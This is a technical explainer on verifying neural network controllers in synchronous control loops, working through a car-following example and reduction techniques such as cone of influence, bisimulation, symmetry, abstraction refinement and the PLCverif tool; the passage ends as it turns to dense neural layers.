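# Verifying neural network controllers in synchronous control loops, and when state can be left out of the proof

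## The synchronous control loop as a mathematical object

A synchronous control loop is a program that governs a machine by repeating a short routine at a fixed rate. In each round, called a cycle, it reads the sensors, computes a command, applies it and waits for the next round. Cruise controls, autopilots and the controllers of chemical plants work this way. The machine or process under control is called the plant. The plant and its controller form a closed loop, because each one's output is the other's input. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns measurements into a command. A neural controller replaces that rule with a trained neural network, whose behaviour is determined by learned numbers that nobody can read as a rule.

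Verification means proving that the loop can never reach a dangerous condition. The proof gets much harder as the number of state variables grows, because their possible combinations multiply. State variables are the quantities the loop carries from one cycle to the next. People who verify control software therefore try to leave out any state that is irrelevant to the danger. For a hand-written rule, they can usually see from the text which quantities the command depends on. A trained network may respond to all its inputs, so a quantity that ought to be irrelevant can still change the command.

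### Computation that takes no time

A processor needs time to compute a command, and its environment changes in the meantime. Reasoning about both at once is difficult, so the theory uses an idealisation called the synchrony hypothesis. In Berry and Rieg's version (*Towards Coq-verified Esterel Semantics and Compiling*, 2019), a reaction has no duration, so the inputs do not change while the program computes and the outputs appear instantly.

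No computer behaves like that, but an engineer can check whether the idealisation is acceptable for a particular machine. *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE* (Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues, 1991) requires only that the program finish reacting before the next event arrives. The compiled code for one reaction contains no loops, so an engineer can bound its longest running time on a given machine quite accurately. A plain feedforward network suits this check well because it performs the same multiplications and additions whatever its inputs. The safety proof depends on this check but does not include it. If a cycle of 0.1 s sometimes takes 0.12 s on a busy processor, a proof in the synchronous model no longer applies to the machine.

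In return, the engineer gets determinism. Garoche and Pesin (2026) describe two programs that share a period. Both read their inputs at the start of the period, and either may finish first. The order makes no difference as long as both write their outputs before the next period begins. According to Caspi (2001), in *Embedded Control*, control engineers developed a synchronous practice on their own, and computer scientists formalised it later. Benveniste, Caspi and colleagues note in *The Synchronous Languages 12 Years Later* that automata, clocked digital circuits and the discrete-time systems of control theory also divide time into discrete instants.

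### A car that follows another

Take a car that follows another on a straight road. The lead car drives at a steady 20 m/s. Three numbers describe the situation: the gap d in metres, the relative speed v in metres per second (the lead car's speed minus the follower's own), and the distance p that the follower has travelled. A cycle lasts 0.1 s. With a prime for the value in the next cycle, the plant obeys

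d' = d + 0.1v

v' = v + 0.1u

p' = p + 0.1(20 − v)

Here u is the command. Because v is the lead's speed minus the follower's, a positive u means that the follower brakes and a negative u that it accelerates. The hand-written controller aims for a gap of 20 m:

u = −0.5(d − 20) − v

The term −0.5(d − 20) pushes the gap toward 20 m, and −v damps the motion. Starting from a gap of 30 m at equal speeds, the first cycles run as follows.

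| Cycle | d (m) | v (m/s) | p (m) | u (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 30 | −0.5 | 2 | −4.5 |
| 2 | 29.95 | −0.95 | 4.05 | −4.025 |
| 3 | 29.855 | −1.3525 | 6.145 | −3.575 |

Few cars accelerate at 5 m/s². The example keeps the arithmetic short at the price of some realism.

During each tenth-of-a-second cycle, the car moves continuously while the command stays fixed. Control engineers call this sample-and-hold or zero-order hold. *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System* (2026) gives the standard definition: the controller computes its command at the start of each sampling interval, from the values sampled there, and keeps it constant until the interval ends. In many real systems the command also arrives one period late, so the loop needs an additional state variable to store the command that has been computed but not yet applied.

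Holding u constant for 0.1 s and solving the equations of motion exactly gives d' = d + 0.1v + 0.005u. The example drops the last term, which at u = −5 is 2.5 cm per cycle. A gap that is positive at the start and end of a cycle could also dip lower in between, by about a centimetre when the follower brakes at 10 m/s². Neither effect matters much for a 20 m gap, but the proof holds only for the simplified equations. Tools for continuous plants account for the motion between samples. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), for instance, bounds the network's command at each sampling instant and then encloses the plant's motion over the interval that follows.

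### The loop as a Lustre program

Lustre is a programming language for such loops. Its industrial variant, Scade, is in use in aviation. Every Lustre variable stands for an infinite sequence of values, one per cycle, and an equation holds in every cycle. Two operators deal with time. If x is the sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, then `pre(x)` is the same sequence one cycle late: an undefined value first, then x₁, x₂ and the rest. The operator `->` supplies the missing start, since `a -> b` equals a in the first cycle and b in all later ones. The car becomes

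```
node follow(d0, v0: real) returns (d, v, p: real);
var u: real;
let
  u = -0.5*(d - 20.0) - v;
  d = d0  -> pre(d + 0.1*v);
  v = v0  -> pre(v + 0.1*u);
  p = 0.0 -> pre(p + 0.1*(20.0 - v));
tel
```

A Lustre program is built from nodes, which are functions from input sequences to output sequences. The order in which a node's equations are written does not affect their meaning; the compiler works out which values to compute first.

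The notation makes the state easy to find. Halbwachs and Raymond, in *Validation of Synchronous Reactive Systems*, observe that every operator except `pre` and `->` works only on current values. Each `pre` adds one state variable, and `->` needs a single Boolean that is true in the first cycle and false afterwards. A node's state also includes the memories of every node it calls, as *Synthesizing Modular Invariants for Synchronous Code* (2014) explains. The car's state is therefore three numbers and one Boolean. The command u is not part of the state because the program recomputes it from d and v in every cycle.

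Some controllers have memory. *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types (Extended)* (Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) verifies a controller for a 20-litre tank that loses 0.1 litres per second. The controller opens a valve when the level falls to 1.5 litres, closes it at 18.5, and otherwise leaves it as it was. At 10 litres the valve may be open or shut, depending on which threshold the level passed last, so the level alone does not determine what happens next and the valve's setting has to count as state. The paper's language lets the programmer write an equation for the tank next to the instruction that reads the real level sensor. Only the equation enters the proof, so the proof cannot show whether the real tank drains faster than the equation allows.

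### The scan cycle of an industrial controller

Factories, water works and railway signals mostly run on programmable logic controllers, rugged computers whose operating system enforces the cycle. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes this scan cycle. The controller copies all its input registers into a block of memory at once, which gives the program a consistent snapshot of the outside world. The user's program then runs from top to bottom, reading only from that block and writing its results to a second one. When the program finishes, the controller copies the second block to the output modules, which drive the valves and motors. It then handles network traffic, resets a watchdog timer and starts over. A cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 ms.

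Freezing the inputs makes half of the synchrony hypothesis literally true, because nothing the program reads can change while it runs. Timers, counters and other variables that keep their values between scans serve the same purpose as `pre` in Lustre. Dantas et al. therefore model a controller program as an endless loop that takes arbitrary new inputs in each round and keeps its stored variables, and they give that loop to a prover.

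### States, reachable states and safety

All these versions of the loop fit one line of notation:

s' = f(s, N(s), w)

The state s contains every value that the loop carries from one cycle to the next, here (d, v, p). The controller N is a function from the state to a command, and the function f describes the plant. The disturbance w is anything the loop does not control and cannot predict, and it may take any value from a stated set W in every cycle. In the example, N(s) is −0.5(d − 20) − v, f is the three update equations, and w is absent because the lead car never changes speed. If the lead car could speed up or brake, its acceleration would be the disturbance and the second equation would be v' = v + 0.1(u + w). A controller with memory, like the one on the tank, can be written in the same form if s includes its memory.

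The description also includes a set I of initial states. For the car, let I contain all states with a gap between 10 and 30 m, a relative speed between −2 and 2 m/s, and p = 0. Let R₀ = I, and let Rₖ₊₁ be the set of all f(s, N(s), w) with s in Rₖ and w in W. The union R of these sets is the set of reachable states, which contains every state the loop can be in.

A safety property is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. If P is the set of states that satisfy it, the loop is safe exactly when R lies inside P. For the car, the property is d > 0, which rules out a collision. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis summarize safety as "nothing bad happens" and contrast it with liveness, which requires that something good eventually happen. Halbwachs, Caspi and their co-authors thought that most of the properties that matter in critical systems are safety properties. For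 example, it matters much more that a train never crosses a red light than that it eventually stops. Safety properties also have a practical advantage, because a finite run is enough to refute one and an engineer can replay that run cycle by cycle.

The answer depends on I as much as on the controller. If the follower starts 5 m behind the lead and closes in at 15 m/s, the hand-written controller brakes at once, but the gap still shrinks from 5 m to 3.5, 2.225, 1.16 and 0.29 m before it turns negative in the fifth cycle, half a second after the start. The controller's first command is to brake at 22.5 m/s². Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, use a similar pair of cars and cap the follower's braking at 8 m/s², so the cars in this example collide even with stronger braking than that paper allows.

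To state a property in Lustre, the engineer writes a second program that runs alongside the first. *The Versatile Synchronous Observer* (Rushby, 2014) defines a synchronous observer as an addition to the model that monitors its state variables and raises a flag when some condition holds. The observer for the car needs one equation, `ok = d > 0.0`, and the proof must show that `ok` is never false. The observer is written in the same language as the system, and the engineer can run it to check whether it expresses the intended property.

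Other properties need observers with memory. Halbwachs and Raymond give one that checks whether an alarm follows every danger signal before a deadline; it must store whether a danger signal has occurred without a subsequent alarm. For the cars of Kenwright and colleagues, a typical requirement is that the gap recover within four cycles of falling below 6 m, and its observer must keep track of the last few cycles. This memory becomes part of the loop's state and makes the proof larger, even though the car itself has not changed.

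Assumptions about the surroundings take the same form. An extra observer sets a flag, `realistic`, that stays true as long as the inputs behave as assumed. The prover must then show that the property holds in every run unless `realistic` has failed. Rushby warns that if the assumptions contradict each other, no run satisfies them and every property comes out true. For example, if the limits on the initial gap were swapped, so that it had to be at least 30 m and at most 10 m, one could prove both that the cars never collide and that they always do. To catch such errors, Rushby suggests asking the model checker for a run that satisfies the assumptions for at least one step beyond the start.

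### A network in place of the formula

A feedforward network passes numbers through layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's results.

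Two neurons are enough to drive the car:

h₁ = ReLU(−0.5d − v + 0·p + 10)

h₂ = ReLU(0.5d + v + 0·p − 10)

u = h₁ − h₂

The two sums are negatives of each other, so at most one neuron is active at a time. At d = 10 and v = −2, the first neuron gives 7 and the second gives 0, so the car brakes at 7 m/s². At d = 30 and v = 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives 5, so u = −5. The network and the hand-written formula give the same output in every state. The network's designer chose to set the weights on p to zero.

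Changing the last line to u = h₁ − 0.4h₂ gives a gentler controller, which brakes as before but accelerates only 40 per cent as strongly. The new command is piecewise linear rather than linear, with one formula where h₁ is active and another where h₂ is. The two formulas meet along the line 0.5d + v = 10. A network with k ReLU neurons can have up to 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive neurons, each with its own linear formula. The two neurons here have at most four patterns, and they are never both active.

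A network is thus a well-defined function that a prover can handle like any other. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) noted that most formal analysis until then had dealt with isolated networks such as image classifiers. Feedback makes verification harder because each command changes the state from which the network computes the next one. Any slack in the bound on one command carries over into the bound on the next state.

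### Why testing does not settle the matter

For the hand-written controller, testing can come close to a proof. The whole loop is linear, so the gap after any number of cycles is a linear function of the initial gap and speed, plus a constant. Over a rectangle of initial values, such a function takes its minimum at a corner, so it is enough to simulate the four corners of I until the motion has died down, which takes a few dozen cycles. The worst start in I is the corner with a gap of 10 m and the follower closing in at 2 m/s. From there the gap falls to about 9.6 m in the fourth cycle and then grows again.

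This argument fails even for the gentler two-neuron network. Its formula changes along a line inside the rectangle, and the trajectories cross that line at different times. After n cycles the gap can have up to 2ⁿ linear pieces, and its lowest point can lie anywhere that pieces meet. Good results at the corners, or at a thousand points in between, therefore don't guarantee good results at the remaining points.

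Disturbances increase the number of possible histories. Kenwright and colleagues simulate one sequence of disturbances, in which a lead car cruises at 20 m/s and then brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. Their follower never comes closer than 6 m. But even a lead car that can only brake or hold its speed in each cycle has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰, over the 100 cycles of a ten-second drive.

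Halbwachs and Raymond expect testing to remain necessary, since some components have no formal description and some systems are too complex to verify. They also point out that a closed loop is awkward to test, because the next realistic input depends on the commands so far. Their group's tool Lurette generates the inputs during the run, choosing randomly at each cycle among those the assumptions allow. It finds faults but cannot show that none remain, and the computation it needs does not depend on the complexity of the program under test.

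Exhaustive search can verify a control loop if the loop has few enough states to visit. In their lecture, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis put the limit of plain enumeration at around a million states. They explain that systems quickly exceed this limit because a counter with n bits has 2ⁿ states, and n processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states. Halbwachs, Caspi and their co-authors found that even a program made of nearly independent parts can have as many states as the product of its parts' state counts.

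Suppose the car's computer stores each variable as a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values. The gap d and the relative speed v together then have about 4.3 billion states, and a simulator that checks a million of them per second needs 72 minutes. Adding the distance travelled, p, multiplies the number of states by 65,536, to 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and the same simulator needs almost nine years, although neither the hand-written command nor the equations for d and v use p. Provers avoid some of this work by treating whole sets of values as one formula. Dantas and his co-authors' tool, for example, covers all 65,536 values of a timer in a single query. Each added variable still makes the formulas larger.

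## Dropping and merging state without changing the verdict

A prover can delete irrelevant variables, such as the distance p that the car has travelled, before it starts. For a program with hundreds of variables, it needs a mechanical rule for finding the irrelevant ones and a proof that deleting them never makes an unsafe loop look safe.

### The cone of influence

The usual rule keeps only the variables in the property's cone of influence and removes the rest from the model, together with their equations. Kofroň, in *Abstractions and Symmetries*, defines the cone as the smallest set that contains the property's variables and every variable that a member's update depends on. To compute it, the tool starts with the variables that the property mentions and adds every variable that their update equations read. It repeats this for the newly added variables until a round adds nothing.

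For the car, the cone starts with d, the only variable in the property d > 0. The equation d' = d + 0.1v adds v. The equation v' = v + 0.1u uses v and the command u, which the hand-written controller computes from d and v, so the second round adds nothing and the cone is {d, v}. The variable p depends on v, but it would enter the cone only if d or v depended on it. Deleting p cuts the simulator's running time from nine years to 72 minutes.

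The tool visits each variable at most once, so computing a cone takes almost no time compared with the proof. Each property has its own cone, however. If the engineer also wants to prove that the car stays on a 5 km test track, no variable can be dropped, because the property mentions p, the equation for p depends on v, and v depends on d. In a small example from Kofroň that amounts to a three-bit counter, a property of the lowest bit needs a model with two states, a property of the middle bit needs four, and a property of the top bit needs all eight. *Fast Cone-Of-Influence Computation and Estimation in Problems with Multiple Properties*, by Loiacono, Palena and colleagues, deals with hardware designs that have many properties, where computing the cones can itself be worth speeding up.

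### Why the verdict stays the same

Let π(s) be the list of values of the cone variables in state s. The initial states of the reduced loop are all π(s) with s in I. Suppose the full loop is in any state s, the reduced loop is in π(s), and both take one step under the same disturbance. The next value of each cone variable depends only on the current values of the cone variables and the disturbance, so it is the same in both loops. Therefore, if the full loop moves to s', the reduced loop moves to π(s').

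Every run of the full loop therefore has a matching run of the reduced loop. Conversely, every reduced run starts at π(s) for some s in I, and the full loop, started at s with the same disturbances, matches it step by step. The property depends only on cone variables, so it fails somewhere in one loop exactly when it fails somewhere in the other. Kofroň states the theorem for all properties in the temporal logic CTL, which can also express, for example, that the loop can always return to its starting state.

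The converse direction relies on the deleted variables always having a next value, and assumptions about the environment can break this. Suppose the engineer assumes that p stays below 5,000 m. At 20 m/s, no run of the full loop can satisfy that assumption for much longer than 250 s, but a reduced loop without p runs forever and might collide after 300 s. The engineer can avoid the problem by computing the cone from the whole statement to be proved, "the property holds unless the assumption has failed". That statement mentions p, so the cone keeps it.

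### What the reduction saves

Biere, Clarke and colleagues (1999), in *Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking*, measured the effect on five control circuits from a processor under design at Motorola. The state of such a circuit consists of one-bit latches, so deleting a latch halves the number of conceivable states. For one circuit, keeping only the cone reduced 371 latches to 77. For another, with 265 latches, it left 113 for two of the properties and 23 for a third. The circuit that shrank least went from 209 latches to 150.

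The paper also sharpens the rule for searches that cover a limited number of cycles. The value of a variable in cycle k can depend only on values from cycle k − 1, those only on values from cycle k − 2, and so on. In the car, the command of cycle 0 changes v in cycle 1 and d only in cycle 2, which is why the table of the first cycles shows a gap of 30 m twice. So a prover that checks the gap up to cycle k can leave out the command of cycle k − 1. In the Motorola circuits, formulas for a five-cycle search averaged 60,951 clauses (individual constraints) without any reduction, 31,725 with the ordinary cone and 26,821 with the sharpened one. At 20 cycles the sharpened cone saved only about 4 per cent over the ordinary one, because almost every variable in the cone can affect the property within that many cycles.

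### When does an equation read a variable?

The two-neuron network that drives the car contains the term 0·p in both of its sums. A tool that looks only at which variables appear in the sums keeps p, while one that first simplifies 0·p to 0 removes it. Both are safe, since a cone of influence that is too large only adds work to the proof. Simplifying first avoids that work, but it seldom helps with trained networks because training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero.

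Program slicing applies the idea of the cone to programs made of statements. A slicing tool keeps the statements that can affect chosen variables at a chosen point and deletes the rest. Slomp (2010), in *Reducing UPPAAL Models Through Control Flow Analysis*, gives the example of a counter that records how often a process has run. The model increments the counter but never uses its value elsewhere, so the slice omits it. Slicing must also account for conditions. If a program sets u to zero when p exceeds 500, then u depends on p even though p does not appear in the value assigned to u.

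According to *Optimization* (2009), a set of university lecture slides, a program can have several different minimal slices, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a given slice is minimal. For instance, the condition in an `if` may never be true, and no algorithm can detect this in every program. Practical tools therefore keep everything that might matter judging by the program text, including some code that never does.

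### The same car in other coordinates

An engineer might equally well describe the two cars by their positions. Let ℓ be the position of the lead car, let p be the follower's own position, and keep v as before. The loop becomes

ℓ' = ℓ + 2

p' = p + 0.1(20 − v)

v' = v + 0.1u, with u = −0.5(ℓ − p − 20) − v

and the property becomes ℓ − p > 0. It mentions ℓ and p, and the equation for p adds v. The cone contains all three variables and nothing can go, although the cars, the controller and the danger are the same as before. The prover also faces a new difficulty, because both positions grow forever and the loop never returns to a state it has visited. In the variables d and v, by contrast, the car settles towards a gap of 20 m and a relative speed of zero.

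The saving therefore depends on the choice of variables, which the engineer makes long before running a prover. For linear loops like this one, a short calculation finds a good choice. It works like the cone algorithm but collects weighted sums of variables instead of single variables. The collection starts with the gap ℓ − p, because the property concerns it. Each cycle changes the gap to ℓ − p + 0.1v, so the calculation adds the relative speed v. The same cycle changes v to 0.9v − 0.05(ℓ − p) + 1, which uses only ℓ − p and v, so the collection is complete. Control theorists call whatever such a collection misses the unobservable part of the system, which here is the position of the pair of cars on the road.

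### Variables that the program overwrites before reading

Suppose the controller runs on an industrial computer and its program stores an intermediate result:

```
e := d - 20.0;
u := -0.5*e - v;
```

The computer keeps e in memory between cycles, so a tool that treats all stored variables as state includes it. A cone computed from the program text also includes e, because the command depends on it. But the program overwrites e before reading it, so e is a dead variable between cycles, and its value from the previous cycle cannot affect anything.

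Dead variables enlarge the state space by recording history. If the lead car can change its speed, the follower can arrive at a gap of 30 m and a relative speed of −0.5 m/s in several ways. It may come from a gap of 30 m at equal speeds while the lead car holds its speed, or from a gap of 30.01 m at −0.1 m/s while the lead car accelerates at 0.905 m/s². The variable e is 10 in the first case and 10.01 in the second. A prover that stores e treats these as two states and explores what follows from each, although the futures are identical. If the program resets e to zero at the end of every cycle, the two states merge.

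Slomp built a tool that inserts such resets into models for UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. In a toy model, a process picks a value from 0 to 9, reads it in the next step and then ignores it until it picks again. Resetting the value after it is read reduced the stored states from 50 to 15. A variable can thus be dead in some phases of a program and live in others. A timer's elapsed time, for example, matters while the timer runs and is dead once it has stopped, provided that the next start resets it to zero. The cone of influence cannot use this, because it keeps or deletes a variable for the whole run.

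### Merging states that behave alike

Deleting p and resetting e both treat different states as one. The general condition for doing this without error is bisimulation, which lecture slides by Katoen define as a symmetric relation between states. Related states must have the same observations, and each successor of one must be related to some successor of the other. For the car, the only observation that matters is whether d > 0. States that agree on the cone variables satisfy both requirements, and so do states that differ only in a dead variable.

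If a bisimulation groups the states into classes, the prover can replace each class with a single state. The runs of the resulting model, called the quotient, have the same observations as the runs of the original loop, so a collision is reachable in the quotient exactly when it is reachable in the loop.

Partition refinement computes the smallest quotient of a finite model. It first groups the states by observation. If some states in a class can step into another class and others cannot, it splits the class, and it repeats this until no class needs splitting. For the three-bit counter, with values 0 to 7, observing only the middle bit gives the initial classes {0, 1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 6, 7}. In the first class, 1 and 5 step into the other class while 0 and 4 do not, and the second class splits similarly. The result is {0, 4}, {1, 5}, {2, 6} and {3, 7}. Each of these classes steps entirely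 into the next, so no further splits are needed. This is the same four-state model that the cone of influence gives, but partition refinement does not use information about which equation reads which bit.

It can also find mergers that cone-of-influence reduction cannot, because it compares behaviour and ignores how the program is written. However, it must process the whole state space, which the reduction was meant to avoid.

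### Symmetry

An engineer who understands the plant can often identify a bisimulation without computing it. Shifting both cars along the road by the same distance a changes (ℓ, p, v) to (ℓ + a, p + a, v). The controller uses only ℓ − p and v, so its command stays the same. The next positions are therefore also shifted by a, and the next relative speed is unchanged. The property ℓ − p > 0 holds after the shift exactly when it held before. States that differ by a shift are therefore bisimilar, and the prover needs only one from each class. The natural choice is the state with p = 0, which is (ℓ − p, 0, v). Its first entry is the gap d, so we recover the description by d and v.

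The argument holds only if the plant, the controller and the property are all unchanged by the shift. It fails if the road has a hill at the third kilometre, or if the property refers to the end of the test track.

Another common symmetry is the exchange of identical parts. Three identical pumps, each in one of four conditions, have 64 combined states. If neither the controller nor the property depends on which pump is which, only the number of pumps in each condition matters, and 20 states remain. According to Slomp, exploiting this symmetry for n identical components can reduce the number of states by at most a factor of n!, the number of ways to order them. In Kofroň's example of a ring whose nodes pass a token around, two states are enough for a ring of any size. To detect such symmetries safely, UPPAAL requires the modeller to declare the components' identity numbers with a special data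 type, which allows only operations that treat all the numbers alike.

### Learning which states to merge

When no symmetry is known and the state space is too large for partition refinement, a tool can guess the classes from examples and then try to prove the guess. *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) does this for loops with integer variables and no disturbances. It allows a looser kind of merging, in which related states must pass through the same sequence of classes but may spend different numbers of cycles in each.

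A decision tree sorts the states into classes by testing whether certain weighted sums of the variables are positive. For each class, the tool also guesses a successor class and a ranking function, which assigns a natural number to every state in the class. In every cycle, the system must either move to the successor class or stay in its current class and reach a state of lower rank. A natural number cannot decrease forever, so the system eventually moves to the successor class. A class may also be its own successor, in which case the system must never leave it.

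The search alternates between two steps. First, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers has a solution, looks for weights that satisfy the conditions on a finite sample of states. Then the solver looks for any state that violates the conditions with those weights. If it finds one, the tool adds that state to the sample and repeats the first step, using a deeper tree if the current one cannot fit the sample. If it finds none, the conditions hold for every state. Because the samples are used only to propose weights, the finished quotient is as reliable as one produced by partition refinement.

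One of the paper's examples is a program that takes two integers and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The method reduces the program's infinitely many states to three classes: pairs that are already equal; unequal pairs of positive numbers, which will become equal; and all other pairs, which never will.

For larger tests, the paper uses protocols that keep the clocks of several computers together. The table gives the time in seconds to prove that the clocks in one of these protocols, TTEthernet, never drift too far apart. For comparison, it includes times for nuXmv, an established model checker, running two different algorithms.

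| States | nuXmv (IC3) | nuXmv (BDDs) | Learned bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2.5 million | over 500 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 250 million | over 500 | 193 | 1.6 |

A finer clock adds states but no classes, so the learning time hardly grows. The method fails when no small quotient exists. Abate and his co-authors describe a counter that counts down to zero while an observer sees whether the current number is even or odd. Each starting number produces a different sequence of observations, so no two states can share a class and the search never ends.

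Disturbances give a state several possible successors. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to loops in which the number of successors has a fixed limit. This covers a lead car that can brake, hold its speed or accelerate by fixed amounts, but not one whose acceleration may be any real number in a range. On one small program, nuXmv with BDDs needed about 77 s for a version with 2¹⁵ states and timed out at 2¹⁷, while learning took 0.42 s for the version with unlimited integers. But nuXmv was faster on the benchmarks closest to the car, in which two robots must not collide. With IC3, it proved safety in 0.02 s, while learning took between 0.5 and 1 s. When the tools checked properties of single runs, learning found no quotient within 500 s for one of the concurrent programs.

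Small quotients also save less work than their size suggests. If the car's loop stops at the first collision, it has three classes under the looser merging: states after a collision, states that lead to one, and states that never do. To separate the last two, the tool has to solve the original safety problem. The method is most attractive when an engineer wants to check many properties on one quotient, or to know which initial states are safe rather than only whether all of them are. The looser merging also discards timing, so to check that the gap recovers within four cycles, the engineer has to include the observer's count in the state, which creates more classes.

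### Removing, freeing and fixing

All the reductions so far are exact. Often a variable does influence the property, but so weakly that a proof should be possible without tracking it. Suppose the engineer adds a correction g(p), which the car looks up in a road map according to its position:

u = −0.5(d − 20) − v + g(p)

All entries in the map lie between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². Now v depends on p, so the cone contains all three variables and none of them can be removed exactly.

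The prover can still free p, which means letting it take any value in a stated range in every cycle instead of tracking it. The correction then becomes an arbitrary number between −0.5 and 0.5, chosen anew each cycle. The true g(p) is always one of the possible choices, so the freed model contains every real run. It also contains runs in which the correction changes in ways no real map would produce. A model that contains every real run and possibly others is an over-approximation. If it has no collision, neither does the real loop. The proof succeeds here because corrections of this size can change the gap by at most about 1.1 m, and without them the gap never falls below 9.6 m, so it stays above 8 m.

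Fixing p at a constant is much more dangerous than leaving it free. With p = 0, the prover checks the loop only with the correction g(0). If someone has typed −12 instead of −0.12 for all positions beyond 500 m, the real car starts to accelerate hard after about 25 s and hits the car in front. The model with p = 0 never uses that entry, so it is safe. With p free, the range of the correction includes −12 and the prover finds a collision.

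| Operation | If the prover finds the model safe | If it finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | The loop is safe | The violation is real |
| Freeing a variable | The loop is safe | The violation may be spurious |
| Fixing it at a constant | Nothing follows for other values | Real only if the variable can keep that value throughout the run |

Fixing a state variable at one value is sound when there is a separate argument for it. A dead variable can be fixed at zero because nothing reads its old value. Setting p = 0 after shifting both cars is harmless because every state is equivalent to one with p = 0. A configuration switch that no equation changes can be fixed if the engineer repeats the proof for each setting.

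Freeing a variable preserves the guarantee only if the stated range includes every value the variable can reach. From the initial states in I, the car's relative speed v reaches about 3.5 m/s in either direction. Freeing v only between −2 and 2, the limits on its initial value, leaves out real behaviour and loses the guarantee. Finding a correct range can require a separate proof.

Spurious violations are common. Biere and colleagues took their circuits out of the processor and left all the inputs free, so the model allowed any input at any time. Of 20 properties, 12 produced a counterexample, and after talking to the designers they concluded that impossible inputs seemed to be behind every one. Merging states too freely also produces spurious violations. In Kofroň's example, a traffic light goes from green to yellow to red and back to green. Merging yellow and red into "stop" gives a model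 in which the light may never turn green again, even though the real light always does. A proof that something bad never happens in the merged model also holds for the real light, but a claim that something can happen may not.

### Restoring variables after a false alarm

In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a prover starts with a model that is far too coarse and uses the false alarms to find what is missing. For the original car, without the map, the prover might track only d and let v take any value between −4 and 4 m/s in each cycle. It soon finds a violation in which the gap starts at 10 m, v is −4 m/s in every cycle, and the gap shrinks by 0.4 m per cycle until it reaches zero in cycle 25.

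The tool then replays this run on the full loop. The real gap starts at 10 m and never falls below 9.6 m, for any initial speed allowed by I. The counterexample is spurious because it depends on v behaving in a way that the controller would prevent. The tool therefore restores the equation for v, and with it the controller. The next attempt succeeds with d and v, without adding p to the model.

In this case refinement ends with exactly the cone of influence. With the map-based correction it can keep fewer variables, since the proof succeeds while p, which is in the cone, is still free. Biere and colleagues describe the cone as a special case of Kurshan's localization, which keeps some variables and frees the rest. If the kept variables include everything they depend on, the freed ones have no effect on the verdict. Refinement looks for a smaller set that still suffices for the proof. With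 finitely many variables the search must end, at worst with the original model after several failed attempts.

The choice of what to free at the start makes a large difference, and the text of a design is a poor guide to it. A proof that a processor adds correctly can ignore the subtraction circuits, but the cone of influence retains them because the same output wire carries both results. In *NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model makes the choice. It reads the design's documentation and the property, then proposes statements in which to replace part of the logic with a free value. An SMT solver checks that each rewritten statement still allows everything the original allowed, and the tool discards those that fail. The tool may assume a fixed value, such as the code for addition, while it looks for places to rewrite, but the proof does not assume that value.

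After a spurious counterexample, the tool works out which free values the violation depended on and restores only the statements for those values. This took 1.65 rounds on average in the paper's longer searches. The average proof time fell from 607 to 335 s with one model checker, AVR, and from 18.7 to 16.9 s with a second, RIC3. Switching from AVR to RIC3 would therefore have saved far more time than the language model did. The gains with RIC3 were larger on problems too hard for a complete proof. On one processor, it searched to an average depth of 225 cycles instead of 129 in the same time. Yan and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and about 95 per cent of its rewrites passed the solver's check. A better model could make the proofs faster, but the solver's check already prevents bad suggestions from making them wrong.

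### The reductions in PLCverif

PLCverif, an open-source tool from CERN, applies these ideas to programmable logic controllers. As Darvas, Blanco and Molnár describe in *PLCverif Re-engineered*, the tool translates the program into an automaton whose transitions carry conditions and assignments, and adds the requirement. It then reduces the automaton and passes the result to an existing model checker such as nuXmv. The reductions are rule-based simplifications and a cone of influence adapted to these automata. They are exact for the requirement being checked, so the tool must rerun them for each new one.

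PLCverif flattens the program before reducing it. It turns nested data structures into separate variables and gives every use of a function block its own copy. This makes the model longer but easier to reduce, because the tool can delete one field of a structure and keep the others. Darvas and colleagues report on the safety program of a test facility for superconducting magnets. The program has about 10,000 lines of code, 120 inputs and 80 outputs. PLCverif checked the assertions for the key safety functions in under 15 minutes and all 163 assertions in about four hours.

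PLCverif also lets the program's inputs take arbitrary values, which amounts to freeing the whole plant rather than a single variable (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022). This suits requirements on the program alone, such as "if the emergency stop is pressed, the output is off at the end of the cycle". It would not work for the car, because no controller can guarantee a safe distance if the measured gap may be 30 m in one cycle and −5 m in the next. When PLCverif finds a violation, it can write out the values of all variables so that an engineer can replay the case in a simulator or on the real controller.

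Numeric variables remain the main obstacle at CERN. The cone of influence cannot remove a numeric input if the requirement depends on it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues were studying ways to simplify numeric variables and a refinement loop that works on whole functions. The loop would begin by letting the outputs of every function in the program take any value. If the requirement held under these conditions, it would hold for the original program too. If it failed, but the functions could not produce the outputs in the counterexample, the tool would restore one function and try again. It would continue until it reached a proof, a real violation or the complete program.

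## Why a trained network makes irrelevant state matter

The reductions in PLCverif work well because people write programs in which each statement reads only a few variables. In a dense layer, the usual building block of small neural controllers, every neuron instead computes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, and training almost never makes a weight exactly zero. So if we look only at the connections, the command depends on every input the network receives.

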